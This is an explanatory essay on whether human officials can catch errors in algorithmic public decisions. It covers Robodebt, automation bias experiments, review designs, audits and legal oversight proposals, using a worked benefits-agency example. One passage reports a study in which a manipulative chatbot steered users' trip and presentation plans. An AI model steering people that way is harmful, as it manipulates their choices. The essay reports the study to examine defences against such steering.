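Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of the Department of Human Services in early 2017 about people being charged debts they did not owe. In March that year, Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal against his decisions. An appeal would have taken the question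 to a level of the tribunal that published its rulings. The department kept using the method until November 2019.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The scheme's history is strong evidence for the value of the checks the department removed, because they supplied information that the annual figure lacked. Reinstating an official only to approve each debt would not have fixed the scheme. Officials had sometimes averaged incomes by hand before 2015, and an official who correctly applies an unlawful formula will confirm an unlawful debt. Taylor and Carney both recognised the fault, but neither could stop the scheme, since Taylor could only write to her superiors and Carney could decide only the cases of people who appealed.

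### Blame and the moral crumple zone

An official may hesitate to override a recommendation because of what will happen if she is wrong. Let *p* be her estimate of the chance that the output is wrong, *B*₁ the blame she expects for a wrong confirmation and *B*₂ the blame for a wrong override. If she considered only the blame, she would override when

*p* × *B*₁ > (1 − *p*) × *B*₂.

If wrongly overriding the output and wrongly accepting it brought equal blame, she would override whenever she thought the output more likely wrong than right. If a wrong override brought four times as much blame as a wrong acceptance, she would need to be more than 80 per cent sure that the output was wrong. She might read the sister's letter, think it 70 per cent likely that the deposit was a loan, and stop the benefit anyway. In signal detection theory, this means the agency has raised her decision threshold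 without changing her ability to recognise errors.

Blame is often unequal in this way because, as Albright suggested of bail judges, officials can defend a decision by pointing to the recommendation. But a person who follows the system can also take the blame when it fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to a failure takes the legal and moral responsibility despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

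One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought it had closed because a light on the control panel went out, but this meant only that the system had sent the signal to close it. They then reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. They received much of the blame, although other people had designed the misleading panel. In another case, the 2009 crash of an Air France flight, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to a crew with little experience of flying by hand at high altitude.

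A benefits official who confirms a wrong output is in a similar position if others chose the model, hid its reasons and gave her nine minutes to review the case. The Detroit detective disciplined after the false facial recognition match was too, although investigators can have real choices, and poor police work can be a separate fault. Elish draws on a few well-known accidents, which help explain how blame shifts to the person nearest the failure but not how often this happens. Blame does not always stay with that person. The Robodebt inquiry placed much of the responsibility on ministers and senior officials, although only after years of unlawful debts.

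### When responsibility makes reviewers more careful

Agencies have reason to keep reviewers responsible for their decisions, because people who expect to answer for a decision may check it more thoroughly. Experiments with automated aids partly support this. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told some participants in a flight simulation that they would have to justify their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission than those who were not accountable. Because the researchers assigned accountability themselves, this is better evidence that accountability reduces errors than the earlier finding that students who felt less responsible made more errors.

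The benefit of accountability depended on what people had to answer for. Accountability for other parts of the job, such as response speed, did not protect them in the same way. An agency that questions officials about late cases but never about wrong decisions gives them a reason to check less.

Professional pilots responded differently from students. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling pilots they were accountable made no clear difference, perhaps because pilots are already held strictly responsible for their work. However, pilots who felt more accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. It is unclear whether feeling accountable made them more careful or whether careful pilots were more likely to feel accountable.

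Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed a much larger body of research and found that accountability improves thinking only under particular conditions. People are most likely to examine their own reasoning when they know before deciding that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience with a legitimate reason to ask. It also helps if they do not know the audience's opinion, and if the audience cares about accuracy and how they reached the decision. When people know the audience's opinion, they often adopt it. When they learn only after deciding that they must explain themselves, they tend to defend the decision.

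Few officials work under all these conditions. A caseworker whose manager openly wants the new system to succeed knows which answer will please the manager. One who has to explain her decision only when she rejects the system's advice is not held accountable for accepting it. Busuioc and Alon-Barkat's planned experiment on accountability would test one of the favourable conditions, advance notice, in decisions made with algorithmic advice.

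## Changing the review task to improve judgement

An agency can also change what officials see during a review, when they see it and which claims reach them. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, sorts most remedies for over-reliance into two types. One type makes people weigh the evidence for themselves, and the other helps them understand the system and how reliable it is. Most experiments on these remedies recruited online workers or clinicians, and very few recruited public officials.

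### Explanations of the output

Explanations are meant to let a reviewer check the model's reasoning as well as its answer, but in many experiments people given explanations accepted wrong advice at least as often as people without them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suggest that checking every explanation takes too much effort, so people form a general opinion of how competent the system is, and the presence of an explanation improves that opinion whatever its content.

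Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that explanations help when checking them is much easier than doing the task alone. They asked online workers to find the exit from a maze with the help of a simulated AI, which suggested the wrong exit about a fifth of the time. Some workers also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, which always crossed a wall when the route was wrong. In small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference. In the largest mazes, where finding the way alone was slow, workers who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Written directions ("left, up, right") were harder to follow and worked less well than highlighting. Workers also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when correct answers earned them more money, so people in these experiments seem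 to have checked the AI when they thought it was worth the effort.

Errors in case files are rarely as obvious as a line through a wall. The benefits official may read that the model counted a March deposit as earnings. This explanation is true, and the bank record confirms the deposit. She can discover the mistake only from the sister's letter, which the explanation does not mention. A list of the documents the model did not use might help her more.

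Results from professionals are discouraging. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. Their choices became significantly less accurate when they received wrong recommendations with limited but easily understood explanations. In the predictive policing study *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, no form of explanation led the 12 police experts and 180 laypeople to trust the system appropriately, and participants often relied on their existing beliefs.

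### Deciding before seeing the output

An official who decides before seeing the algorithm's recommendation cannot anchor on it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this order with 150 laypeople in Spain. Participants read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI system also rated each case, and in one case its rating contradicted the statements. Half the participants gave their own judgement before seeing the AI's rating, then confirmed or changed the AI's rating. The other half did these steps in reverse order.

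| Participants who were correct | AI's rating first | Own judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, case with wrong advice | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Decision with the wrong advice on screen | 34.2% | 43.2% |
| Own judgement, both cases with right advice | 63.2% | 35.1% |

Participants who had not yet seen the wrong advice judged that case much better than those who had. After seeing it, many of the first group abandoned a correct judgement, and the remaining difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Of the 74 who had judged first, 10 accepted the AI's verdict, 32 reached the correct one and the other 32 settled on "medium". The wrong advice mostly made people unsure, but a benefits official has no middle option when deciding whether to stop a payment.

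A second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers and nine cases, gave a similar result. In the three cases where the advice was wrong, 31.3 per cent of those who had judged first got all three right with the advice on screen, compared with 29.5 per cent of the others. The advantage of seeing correct advice early was no longer significant. Green and Chen's online workers had made their best predictions when they estimated first, so the evidence for the method is mixed. Both sets of results come from laypeople.

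The EDPS suggests asking officials for a first decision, before they see the model's output, in tasks that are not urgent, because this makes automation bias easier to detect. An agency that records these decisions could count how often officials changed a right decision to a wrong one after seeing the output, which ordinary override rates do not measure.

For the benefits agency, the main drawback is time. Suppose an official working alone needs 30 minutes for each claim and gets 10 per cent wrong, the model gets 5 per cent wrong, and their errors are independent. Across 10,000 claims, they disagree about 1,400, and the model is right in 950 of these. If the official always kept her own decision, she would leave 1,000 errors, twice as many as the model. Agudo and colleagues suggest that another person or a committee should examine such disagreements. A colleague who settled 80 per cent of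 them correctly would get 280 wrong, and the 50 claims that both the official and the model got wrong would go unnoticed. The total of 330 errors is lower than the model's 500, but the first decisions alone take 5,000 hours, compared with 1,500 hours at nine minutes per claim.

The official and the model may well make the same mistakes. If the official also mistakes the March deposit for earnings, the recommendation to stop the benefit will seem to confirm her view, and nobody will look at the claim again. Deciding before seeing the recommendation protects the claimant only if the official finds the letter without help.

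### Prompts that force deliberation

Doctors and pilots use checklists and planned pauses to interrupt habitual thinking, as *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) explains. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca and colleagues tested them with AI advice on 199 American online workers, who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75 per cent of the time. Some workers saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to do one of three things: click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice before it appeared.

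When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, workers who immediately saw its suggestion agreed with it 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for those with a forcing function. The forcing function raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8 to 27 per cent, still well below the 49 per cent among people who had no AI. Over all the meals, though, the two groups with AI were about equally accurate, at 56 and 57 per cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the forcing functions also made people less willing to follow correct advice. In the terms used for the benefits agency, they raised both the catch rate and the false override rate.

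Workers found these versions more complex. Those who liked and trusted the system more also tended to do worse when its advice was wrong, so staff satisfaction is a poor guide to which design an agency should buy. The benefits were uneven. Among people who enjoy mental effort, the share who made the best replacement despite wrong advice rose from 2 to 11 per cent. Among other people it rose from 3 to 6 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance. Both groups, however, became much better at finding the right ingredient.

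Later experiments have not clearly repeated this success. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested warnings on 150 people in the United States who planned a trip and a work presentation with a manipulative chatbot. Without warnings, people followed its steering 71.7 per cent of the time. A warning that appeared at the right moment and needed no reply reduced this to 53.7 per cent. When people also had to write a reply, the researchers detected no improvement over having no warning. Each version had only 30 participants, so the experiment may have missed a modest benefit from the written reply. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Vejandla and colleagues in which forcing functions failed to reduce the effect of biased AI advice on decisions about mental health emergencies.

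For a benefits agency, a brief alert such as "this file contains a letter dated after the deposit" is worth testing before trying a compulsory pause on every claim, because an official who meets the same pause fifty times a day may just wait for it to end. However, the alert can appear only if a program has recognised that the letter matters.

### Confidence displays and neutral wording

A confidence display shows the reviewer the model's estimate of how likely each output is to be right. If the estimates are well calibrated, outputs shown with 70 per cent confidence are right about 70 per cent of the time, and the official can spend longer on those than on outputs shown with 99 per cent. The EDPS recommends that systems provide confidence scores. In the meal experiment, however, workers who also saw a confidence figure whenever the AI was uncertain did no better than those who saw only the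 explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant overall benefit from confidence displays either.

A confidence figure can direct officials' attention to doubtful outputs, but even a well-calibrated one takes attention away from confident errors. The benefits model might be 97 per cent confident that the March deposit was earnings because nearly all similar deposits in its training data were. It would still be wrong about three in every hundred such claims, and the display would encourage the official to move on quickly from all three.

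An agency could instead have its system flag features of a case without recommending a decision. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an online experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts chose whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. *Just Following AI Orders*, which covers the same research, reports that their decisions were unbiased without advice. When a biased system recommended an action, both groups chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the system only flagged features of the case, their decisions remained unbiased.

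A benefits screen could follow this approach by showing "unexplained deposit in March" instead of "stop payment". The official would then have to decide what the deposit means, with no recommendation to approve. But a neutral flag also gives the official less help when the model is right. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) found no significant difference in time-critical medical decisions between showing an AI summary of the patient's information and adding a recommendation to it. The summary alone was not significantly better than no AI support, so the experiment gives little reason to expect either version to help much. Flags can also introduce bias if the software flags some groups more often than others.

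### Training with known errors

The simplest training tells people that the system makes mistakes. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images made of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong advice about images with one particular mixture. Participants who had been warned misclassified 32 per cent of those images, and those who had not misclassified 35 per cent. In a second phase, the figures were 15 and 24 per cent. The warning seems to have helped more with time, but people who never had the AI's help misclassified only 4 and 6 per cent of the same images in the two phases.

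The EDPS goes further and recommends training officials on cases that the system got wrong. It cites research in which experiencing failures during training reduced automation bias. Green cites other studies in which training and instructions made no difference, perhaps because reading that a system can fail has less effect than seeing it fail. Experience does not always work either. The maze workers had practised with immediate feedback that showed them two suggestions were wrong, but many still accepted wrong suggestions later. A researcher writing in The Parliament Magazine reported an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice.

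An agency has to choose the cases it uses to train officials carefully. If half of them contain errors, officials may learn to distrust a model that is right 95 per cent of the time and override too many correct outputs. Realistic files would teach more than a lecture on automation bias, because an official who has once found a letter showing that a suspicious deposit was a loan knows what to look for. Such training will not teach her to recognise mistakes that nobody has discovered yet, or new ones that appear when the supplier updates the model.

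### Planted test cases

This training can continue at work, as it does in airport security. Threat Image Projection inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable times and immediately tells the screener whether she found or missed each one. The EDPS recommends the method to keep reviewers alert, but gives no figures on how much it improves detection.

A benefits agency could add invented claims with wrong recommendations to an official's ordinary work, if its software prevents them from triggering real payments. One planted claim a day would take her nine minutes and raise the share of claims with errors from 5 to about 7 per cent. That is a small change, so it would do little to counter people's tendency to miss errors that are rare. Knowing that any claim might be a test could have more influence, as could feedback on the planted claims.

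The clearest benefit is that the agency can measure how often officials catch errors, because it knows which planted recommendations are wrong. But individual results would take a long time to become reliable. An official who had caught 20 of 50 planted errors after 50 working days would have an estimated catch rate of 40 per cent, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 54 per cent. Pooling results across a whole office would give a useful figure within weeks. The agency should also plant correct recommendations in files that look odd, or officials could get a perfect score by overriding everything suspicious.

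Planted cases test only the errors their designers thought of. An office that always hides a letter at the back of the file will train its staff to look there. Offices can also use planted cases before a system goes live. In *Bias in the Loop*, an article on fraud detection in US federal agencies, Ugale (2026) argues that pilots should study how examiners use AI outputs as well as whether the model is accurate. The Parliament Magazine article calls for randomised trials to test whether people can use a particular system's good advice and reject its bad advice.

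### Reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing

Under many procedures, officials must give reasons only when they reject the output, as with the Home Office's IPIC tool. The rules are stricter for RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Agudo and colleagues report that a second person must validate any change an official makes to its estimate, and that officials disagree with it only 3.2 per cent of the time. The extra step gives busy officials a reason to agree, though nobody has shown that it causes the low rate of disagreement.

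Asking for reasons in both cases would remove that difference in effort. It might also make officials look for evidence, as in Skitka's experiments, where people who had to justify the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors. The written reply in *AI Watchdog* suggests that not all writing helps, although replying to a chatbot alert is quite different from justifying a decision to a supervisor. Neither Skitka's experiments nor *AI Watchdog* tested officials who had to explain why they agreed with a recommendation.

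The wording of the question probably matters. An official can answer "Why do you agree?" with the same sentence fifty times a day. If the form asks which document shows that the March deposit was earnings, she has to look for one, and she may pause if she can't find it. Even so, she could cite the bank record in good faith and never read the letter.

If officials spent two minutes writing reasons for every decision, 10,000 claims would take 333 hours, and nearly all of that time would go to defending correct recommendations. The agency could require written reasons only for recommendations to stop a benefit. It could also require them for a random sample of other claims, as long as it tells officials before they decide a claim that they may have to explain their decision. Someone must read the reasons, because officials will soon stop taking care over them if they discover that nobody does.

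### Sending only some claims to an official

An agency can give each review more time by reviewing fewer claims. It might select claims where the model's prediction is least certain, or where a mistake would do the most harm. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that hands a case to an official when income records conflict with what the claimant declared. It also warns against assuming that software will do this unless its designers have built in a way to recognise and transfer such cases.

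Uncertainty is different from risk. If a model gives a claim a 95 per cent chance of being fraudulent, the risk is high but the prediction is fairly certain, while a score of 50 per cent means that fraud is as likely as not. Officials need to know whether they are reviewing a claim because its risk is high or because the prediction is uncertain.

With 1,500 hours available, the benefits agency can review all 10,000 claims for nine minutes each or 2,000 claims for 45 minutes each. Suppose that a nine-minute review catches 40 per cent of errors and a 45-minute review catches 80 per cent, and that reviewers wrongly override 1 per cent of correct recommendations in either case. The model recommends stopping 2,000 claims and continuing 8,000, and is wrong on 5 per cent of each group. The 2,000 least certain claims contain 300 of the 500 errors and have the same mix of recommendations as the full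 set.

| Claims reviewed | Errors left | Of which wrongful stops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 100 |
| All 10,000, for nine minutes | 395 | 136 |
| 2,000 least certain, for 45 minutes | 277 | 66 |
| 2,000 recommendations to stop, for 45 minutes | 439 | 20 |

Reviewing every claim briefly leaves more people wrongly without a benefit than reviewing none, because officials mistakenly stop some of the many payments that the model was right to continue. Reviewing only uncertain claims leaves the fewest errors, while reviewing only recommendations to stop payment leaves the fewest wrongful stops. These results depend on the assumed rates, especially the assumption that officials catch twice as many errors when they have five times as long.

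If the model is 97 per cent confident that the March deposit was earnings, selection by uncertainty will leave the claimant's file unread, and her benefit will stop because of an error that no official had a chance to catch. Selection by stakes would send her claim to an official with 45 minutes to review it, enough to read the whole file and find the letter. But nobody would check the 400 claims that the model wrongly recommended continuing, and some of those claimants might later have to repay the money.

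Selection also changes the legal position in the EU, because Article 22 would apply to the 8,000 recommendations that take effect without review by an official. To reduce the danger of errors the system makes with high confidence, the EDPS suggests checking a representative sample of outputs, and checking more where risk is high or confidence is low. In the example of selection by uncertainty, 200 of the 8,000 unreviewed outputs are wrong, so a random sample of 400 would contain about ten errors. Careful reviewers would probably find enough of them to reveal a recurring problem with family loans. But such sampling usually happens after a decision has taken effect, and it does not directly help claimants whose files are not sampled.

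## Checking the whole system instead of relying on each reviewer

An agency can learn how well its model and reviewers work together by deciding a random sample of claims again from scratch, even if this helps few claimants. Some scholars would make such checks the public's main protection. Others think a well-tested system should sometimes decide alone, or would keep a person involved for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

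### Patterns that no single file shows

Suppose the benefits model is wrong about 4 per cent of claims from citizens and 12 per cent of claims from foreign nationals, who make one claim in eight. Its overall error rate is 5 per cent. An official who reviews 1,000 claims in a month will see 35 wrong outputs about citizens and 15 about foreign nationals. If she catches 40 per cent of the errors in each group, she corrects 14 about citizens and 6 about foreign nationals, so the model seems to her to make most of its mistakes about citizens. An auditor who re-examined 400 random claims from each group would find about 16 errors in the citizens' claims and 48 in the foreign nationals' claims, a difference far too large to be explained by chance.

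A model can also get worse without anyone changing it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) gives the example of a model trained on disability claims from before the pandemic, which may do badly on claims involving long COVID. If the benefits model's error rate rose from 5 to 7 per cent, an official with fifty claims a day would see one more wrong output a day and catch one more every two or three days, so she would probably not notice the change. A monthly sample of 400 claims would contain about 28 errors instead of 20. That difference could be chance in one month, but it would be very unlikely to last a whole year by chance.

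Caputo suggests random audits to find officials who approve recommendations faster than anyone could check them, and officials who never override or seem to do so at random. Case software often records when a file was open, so many agencies already have the data to check speed. But an official can defeat that check by leaving files open without reading them, and an override rate alone is weak evidence of good or bad reviewing. To judge its reviewers, the agency needs a second official to decide some of the same claims without seeing the recommendation or the first decision.

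### Testing and public approval before use

Green wants agencies to do much of this work before a system affects anyone. He objects to rules requiring human review partly because reviewers miss errors and partly because the rules make doubtful systems look acceptable. Austria's public employment service, for example, uses an algorithm to help decide what support jobseekers should get. It has praised the algorithm as objective and precise, but when the public raised concerns, it also called the result only a "second opinion" for staff to review. Green argues that this lets an agency take credit for the machine's accuracy and blame its staff for the machine's mistakes.

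He would object even if reviewers were perfect, because an accurate system can still extend surveillance or entrench inequality, and good review would make it harder for critics to argue that the agency should not use the system at all. His evidence is largely statements by agencies, vendors and courts defending particular tools. These statements show that the defenders cite human review to justify the tools, but not that they would have dropped the tools without it.

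Green proposes "institutional oversight" in two stages instead of a general duty to have a reviewer. First, the agency must justify the algorithm in writing. He would rule out some uses however accurate they are, and cites facial recognition and predictive policing as uses that many scholars and communities want banned. For other uses, the justification depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests for the task, is open to inspection and is reliable enough for the stakes.

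| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only officials | Only officials |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only officials |

For decisions marked "mainly or only officials" in the table, an algorithm may play a part only if rigorous research shows that it helps. Green accepts nearly full automation of rule-bound decisions when the system is well tested, and he warns that too much human involvement could make those decisions worse.

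Under Green's proposal, an agency that plans to combine an algorithm with human review must test them together. He would start with laypeople, who are cheap to recruit and can reveal obvious problems, and then test practitioners in a laboratory. The agency could adopt the system only if the results suggested that officials can do the checking expected of them and that decisions improve. Green found no policy that required such a test.

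In a joint test, twenty officials spending nine minutes on each claim could review 4,000 past claims in four working days. If 5 per cent of the outputs were wrong, they would see 200 errors, enough to estimate a catch rate of 40 per cent to within about 7 percentage points. Establishing the right answers beforehand would take longer, since someone would have to investigate all 4,000 claims thoroughly. An agency could save time by using fewer claims and making half the outputs wrong, but people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common, so the test would overstate the reviewers' usual catch rate.

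In the second stage, the public or an elected body must approve the agency's report. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's permission before using surveillance technology. The department publishes a report on the technology's uses and effects, and the council discusses it at an open meeting before accepting or rejecting the proposal. State and federal agencies could use the notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and considers public comments before adopting it.

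Such procedures can be very slow. Caputo describes how a US agency took three years and had to process 700,000 comments to change one number in the air quality standard for fine particles. While a useful system waits for approval, people remain subject to the old process, which may be worse.

### Comparing the machine with the officials it would replace

In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) begin with the faults of human decision-making. They point out that individual officials have failings, that a group that shares a bias tends to exaggerate it, and that decisions on American disability benefits differ markedly from one official to another. They accept that algorithms make mistakes too, but think an agency should ask whether a particular tool does better than people at a particular task. If it does, they see nothing inherent in US law to stop the tool from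 deciding alone.

They cite research estimating that algorithms could reduce jailing before trial by up to 42 per cent with no change in crime, and could help environmental inspectors identify up to 600 per cent more violators of water pollution rules. Both figures project what would happen if agencies used the algorithms. Like the studies of judges' overrides, the bail estimate relies on inferences about how detained defendants would have behaved if released.

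Coglianese and Lai also point out that an agency may find it easier to fix one shared algorithm than to retrain many officials. This is an advantage over a workforce with many different habits, but a shared algorithm also applies any mistake to everyone at once, as Robodebt did with its averaged incomes. The agency can fix the mistake only if somebody looks for it and has the authority to act.

An agency that automates a decision still has to justify it. Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, compares a learning algorithm to a thermometer. An official who penalises a company for storing food too warm does not have to explain how a thermometer works, only to show that it measures temperature accurately. He argues that an agency could likewise justify using an algorithm by describing in general terms how it works and showing that it meets its objective at least as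 well as the current process.

This analogy works best where the agency can find out the truth independently, as when it predicts which factories are breaking pollution limits and then inspects them. It is much weaker for a judgement such as whether someone is too ill to work. If the agency can compare the algorithm only with officials' earlier decisions, a close match shows that the algorithm reproduces those decisions well, including the mistaken ones.

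Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that the failings of human decision-makers do not justify automation. Decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that, in their view, algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. They also argue that automated decisions rely too much on what can be counted, which changes the decision itself. For example, a program meant to assess whether a claimant can work may in effect check whether her medical codes resemble those of earlier successful claimants. But they also think that people often review algorithmic output badly, so their argument offers little support for adding an official to approve the program's answer.

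The law professor Aziz Huq questions whether people should have a general right to a human decision. He considers several grounds for one, including accuracy, the person's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, and the wish for individual treatment, and finds that none justifies the right in every case. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he prefers "better machines rather than their substitution with humans" unless there is reason to think machine errors are harder to cure than human ones. He concedes that people may remain better at some decisions.

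Huq would instead let people go to court to enforce a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* explains that this right entitles people to a reliable tool more than to a correct result. Even a perfectly calibrated model can be wrong about the woman with the March deposit, so she could still lose her benefit when her right has been fully respected.

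### Individual justice and the right to be heard

People who defend human judgement on grounds of individual justice have cases like hers in mind. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) notes that every rule has exceptions, and proposes judging rules derived from data by individualisation, uncertainty and harm. On this approach, a small chance of error might be acceptable when officials choose which tax returns to examine, but not when they cut off a family's income without looking into the family's circumstances.

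A right to be heard concerns the claimant's part in the decision as well as the official's. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, notes that research on human oversight usually focuses on the professional who uses the system. Researchers should also examine whether the person affected can understand, question and reshape the decision. Coglianese is far more optimistic about automation, but he too fears that an automated state could lack empathy. He wants people to still be able to deal with a human being, speak for themselves and have their difficulties acknowledged.

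None of this requires an official who approves outputs. The 1,500 hours the benefits agency spends on nine-minute reviews would be enough for a 45-minute conversation with each of the 2,000 claimants whose payments the model recommends stopping. The woman with the March deposit would probably mention her sister's loan as soon as the official asked about the money, and nobody would have to find the letter. A conversation can therefore improve accuracy as well as show respect, because it brings in information the model never had.

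Replacing file review with conversations can bring back the unequal treatment that made automation attractive. Articulate claimants may get more sympathy than frightened ones, and officials who are free to make exceptions may make them for people like themselves. An agency that made this change would still need to compare results across groups.

### Whether auditors and courts can do better

Caputo proposes how American law could rely on system-level checks. US federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them high-impact, while the government is cutting its expert staff. He would require an agency to keep a "Model and System Dossier" on any AI system it relies on for rules or individual decisions. The dossier would record the system's purpose and data, how well it performs for different groups, how the agency monitors it, how it has changed and who is responsible for it. It would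 also cover the reviewer, including whether she sees every output and uses her discretion in practice.

To decide whether an update changes the rule that the system applies, Caputo would consider whether it substantially alters how many people qualify, which factors drive the results, how different groups fare or how the model is built. If the update did change the rule, the agency would have to update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects. For example, if retraining made the benefits model treat every unexplained deposit as earnings, claimants would learn that they now needed to document family loans.

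Courts would apply what Caputo calls "deference to audit". Judges would presume that the technical side of an agency's decision was reasonable if the agency had tested, documented and monitored its system to a defined standard, and an independent party had verified this. A claimant could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests had missed. Someone who has just lost her income may be unable to do this unless a lawyer or campaign group takes up her case.

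Judges have the same limits of knowledge and attention as other people. Caputo opens his article with Simon's remark that people "satisfice because they have not the wits to maximize". He also quotes Justice John Paul Stevens, who told his colleagues during a technical case about air pollution, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Judges who defer to an audit don't have to assess the model themselves, but the auditors who assess it have the same human limits.

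Auditors have some advantages over a reviewer. They can choose a question, spend 30 minutes on a claim and combine hundreds of results, so they can find a pattern even if they make many mistakes. In the example of citizens and foreign nationals, where the model's true error rates are 4 and 12 per cent, suppose that the auditors get 10 per cent of claims wrong, independently of the model. They will disagree with the model about roughly 13 per cent of citizens' claims and 20 per cent of foreign nationals' claims. The audit greatly overstates the number of errors, but the gap between the groups is still visible. If the auditors share the model's bias, however, they will agree with its wrong outputs about foreign nationals, and the gap will shrink or disappear.

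In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) assumes that overseers may be incompetent or have harmful incentives. He draws on the idea in democratic theory that people can trust a government more when its institutions are designed for distrust. His six principles for oversight are justification, periodic mandates, collective decisions, limited institutional powers, accountability that courts can enforce, and transparency. A benefits agency could apply them by appointing auditors for two-year terms, having two of them decide each sampled claim separately, and publishing the results.

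More overseers will not help much if they make the same mistakes. Each extra layer of review also takes staff time, and at some point the agency has to stop adding them.

The most relevant evidence that checking a whole system works comes from agencies that had no algorithm to review. Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that courts and legislatures are badly placed to supervise agencies' algorithms, because lawsuits are sporadic and focus on individual errors. His main example is US disability insurance, where repeated reforms and court cases failed to make decisions more accurate or consistent. Agencies' own quality programmes have often done better, though some have failed. These programmes suggest that an agency can improve a large body of casework, but they dealt with officials' decisions, so they don't show that an agency can audit a model and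 its reviewers.

Caputo acknowledges that an agency's own auditors may miss the same problems as the team they examine, so he would add oversight by inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office and a central body for high-impact systems. He says his plan will fail unless oversight becomes cheaper relative to the complexity of the systems, for instance because one audit can cover millions of decisions. If audit costs rise in step with complexity, the dossier will only add paperwork.

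### Registers, appeals and the power to stop

Public registers show outsiders which algorithms an agency uses. The Dutch city that de Troya and colleagues studied lists 18 systems in use, including the benefits program Avola. The Avola entry records that the city has assessed the program's effects on data protection and fundamental rights, but gives no findings. The researchers obtained the rights assessment and found no evidence of violations. But the response to the form's question about how the city measured errors was that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them.

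The city's aldermen rely on such assessments when they decide whether to approve a system. They can therefore give a version of the public approval that Green wants without anyone having counted the errors. De Troya and colleagues warn that merely declaring an assessment may give the public a false sense of security, and Green makes the same criticism of human review. The study covered one city and eight participants, so it cannot show how common the problem is.

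Registers may help officials inside an agency more than people outside it. Auditors in Rotterdam found it unclear whom the city's register was meant to inform. But de Troya and colleagues also cite research by Nieuwenhuizen that found a "disciplinary effect", in which officials who have to fill in a register take stock of their systems and think about the risks.

Appeals help people whom a random sample would miss, but they can also add errors. Psyche gives the example of a grading algorithm whose low grades wealthy parents challenge even when they are right. If those hearing the appeals are too generous, the number of wrong grades goes up. In the benefits agency, suppose the model has stopped 2,000 payments, 100 of them wrongly. Thirty of those 100 claimants appeal, as do 300 of the other 1,900. A tribunal that accepts 80 per cent of the justified appeals and 10 per cent of the unjustified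 ones corrects 24 errors and creates 30. That is still a good result if a wrongful stop is five times as bad as a wrongful payment, but 76 people remain wrongly without their benefit.

The agency could help some of them by studying why appeals succeed. If nine of the 24 good appeals involved family loans, it could search its records for similar deposits and reopen those claims too. In the Dutch city, complaints about a decision go to the caseworker responsible for it, and de Troya and colleagues think nobody may be compiling these complaints. A fault that affects hundreds of people could then look like unrelated complaints.

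Finding a fault protects people only if someone can make the agency stop. Courts may hesitate to cancel every decision a faulty system has made, because this could put millions of correct awards in doubt and leave claimants waiting while the agency decided their cases again. Caputo thinks it will often be better for courts to send the matter back to the agency and leave the decisions in force meanwhile, unless the system has systematically refused people who qualify.

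An agency could avoid some of this difficulty by setting a limit in advance. For instance, it might suspend the model's recommendations to stop benefits whenever its monthly samples showed that more than a certain share were wrong. Officials would then have to decide those 2,000 claims without the model, which would take 1,000 hours at 30 minutes each. An agency that has dismissed its experienced staff, or has let them forget how to assess a claim, may be unable to switch the model off even when it knows the model is failing.
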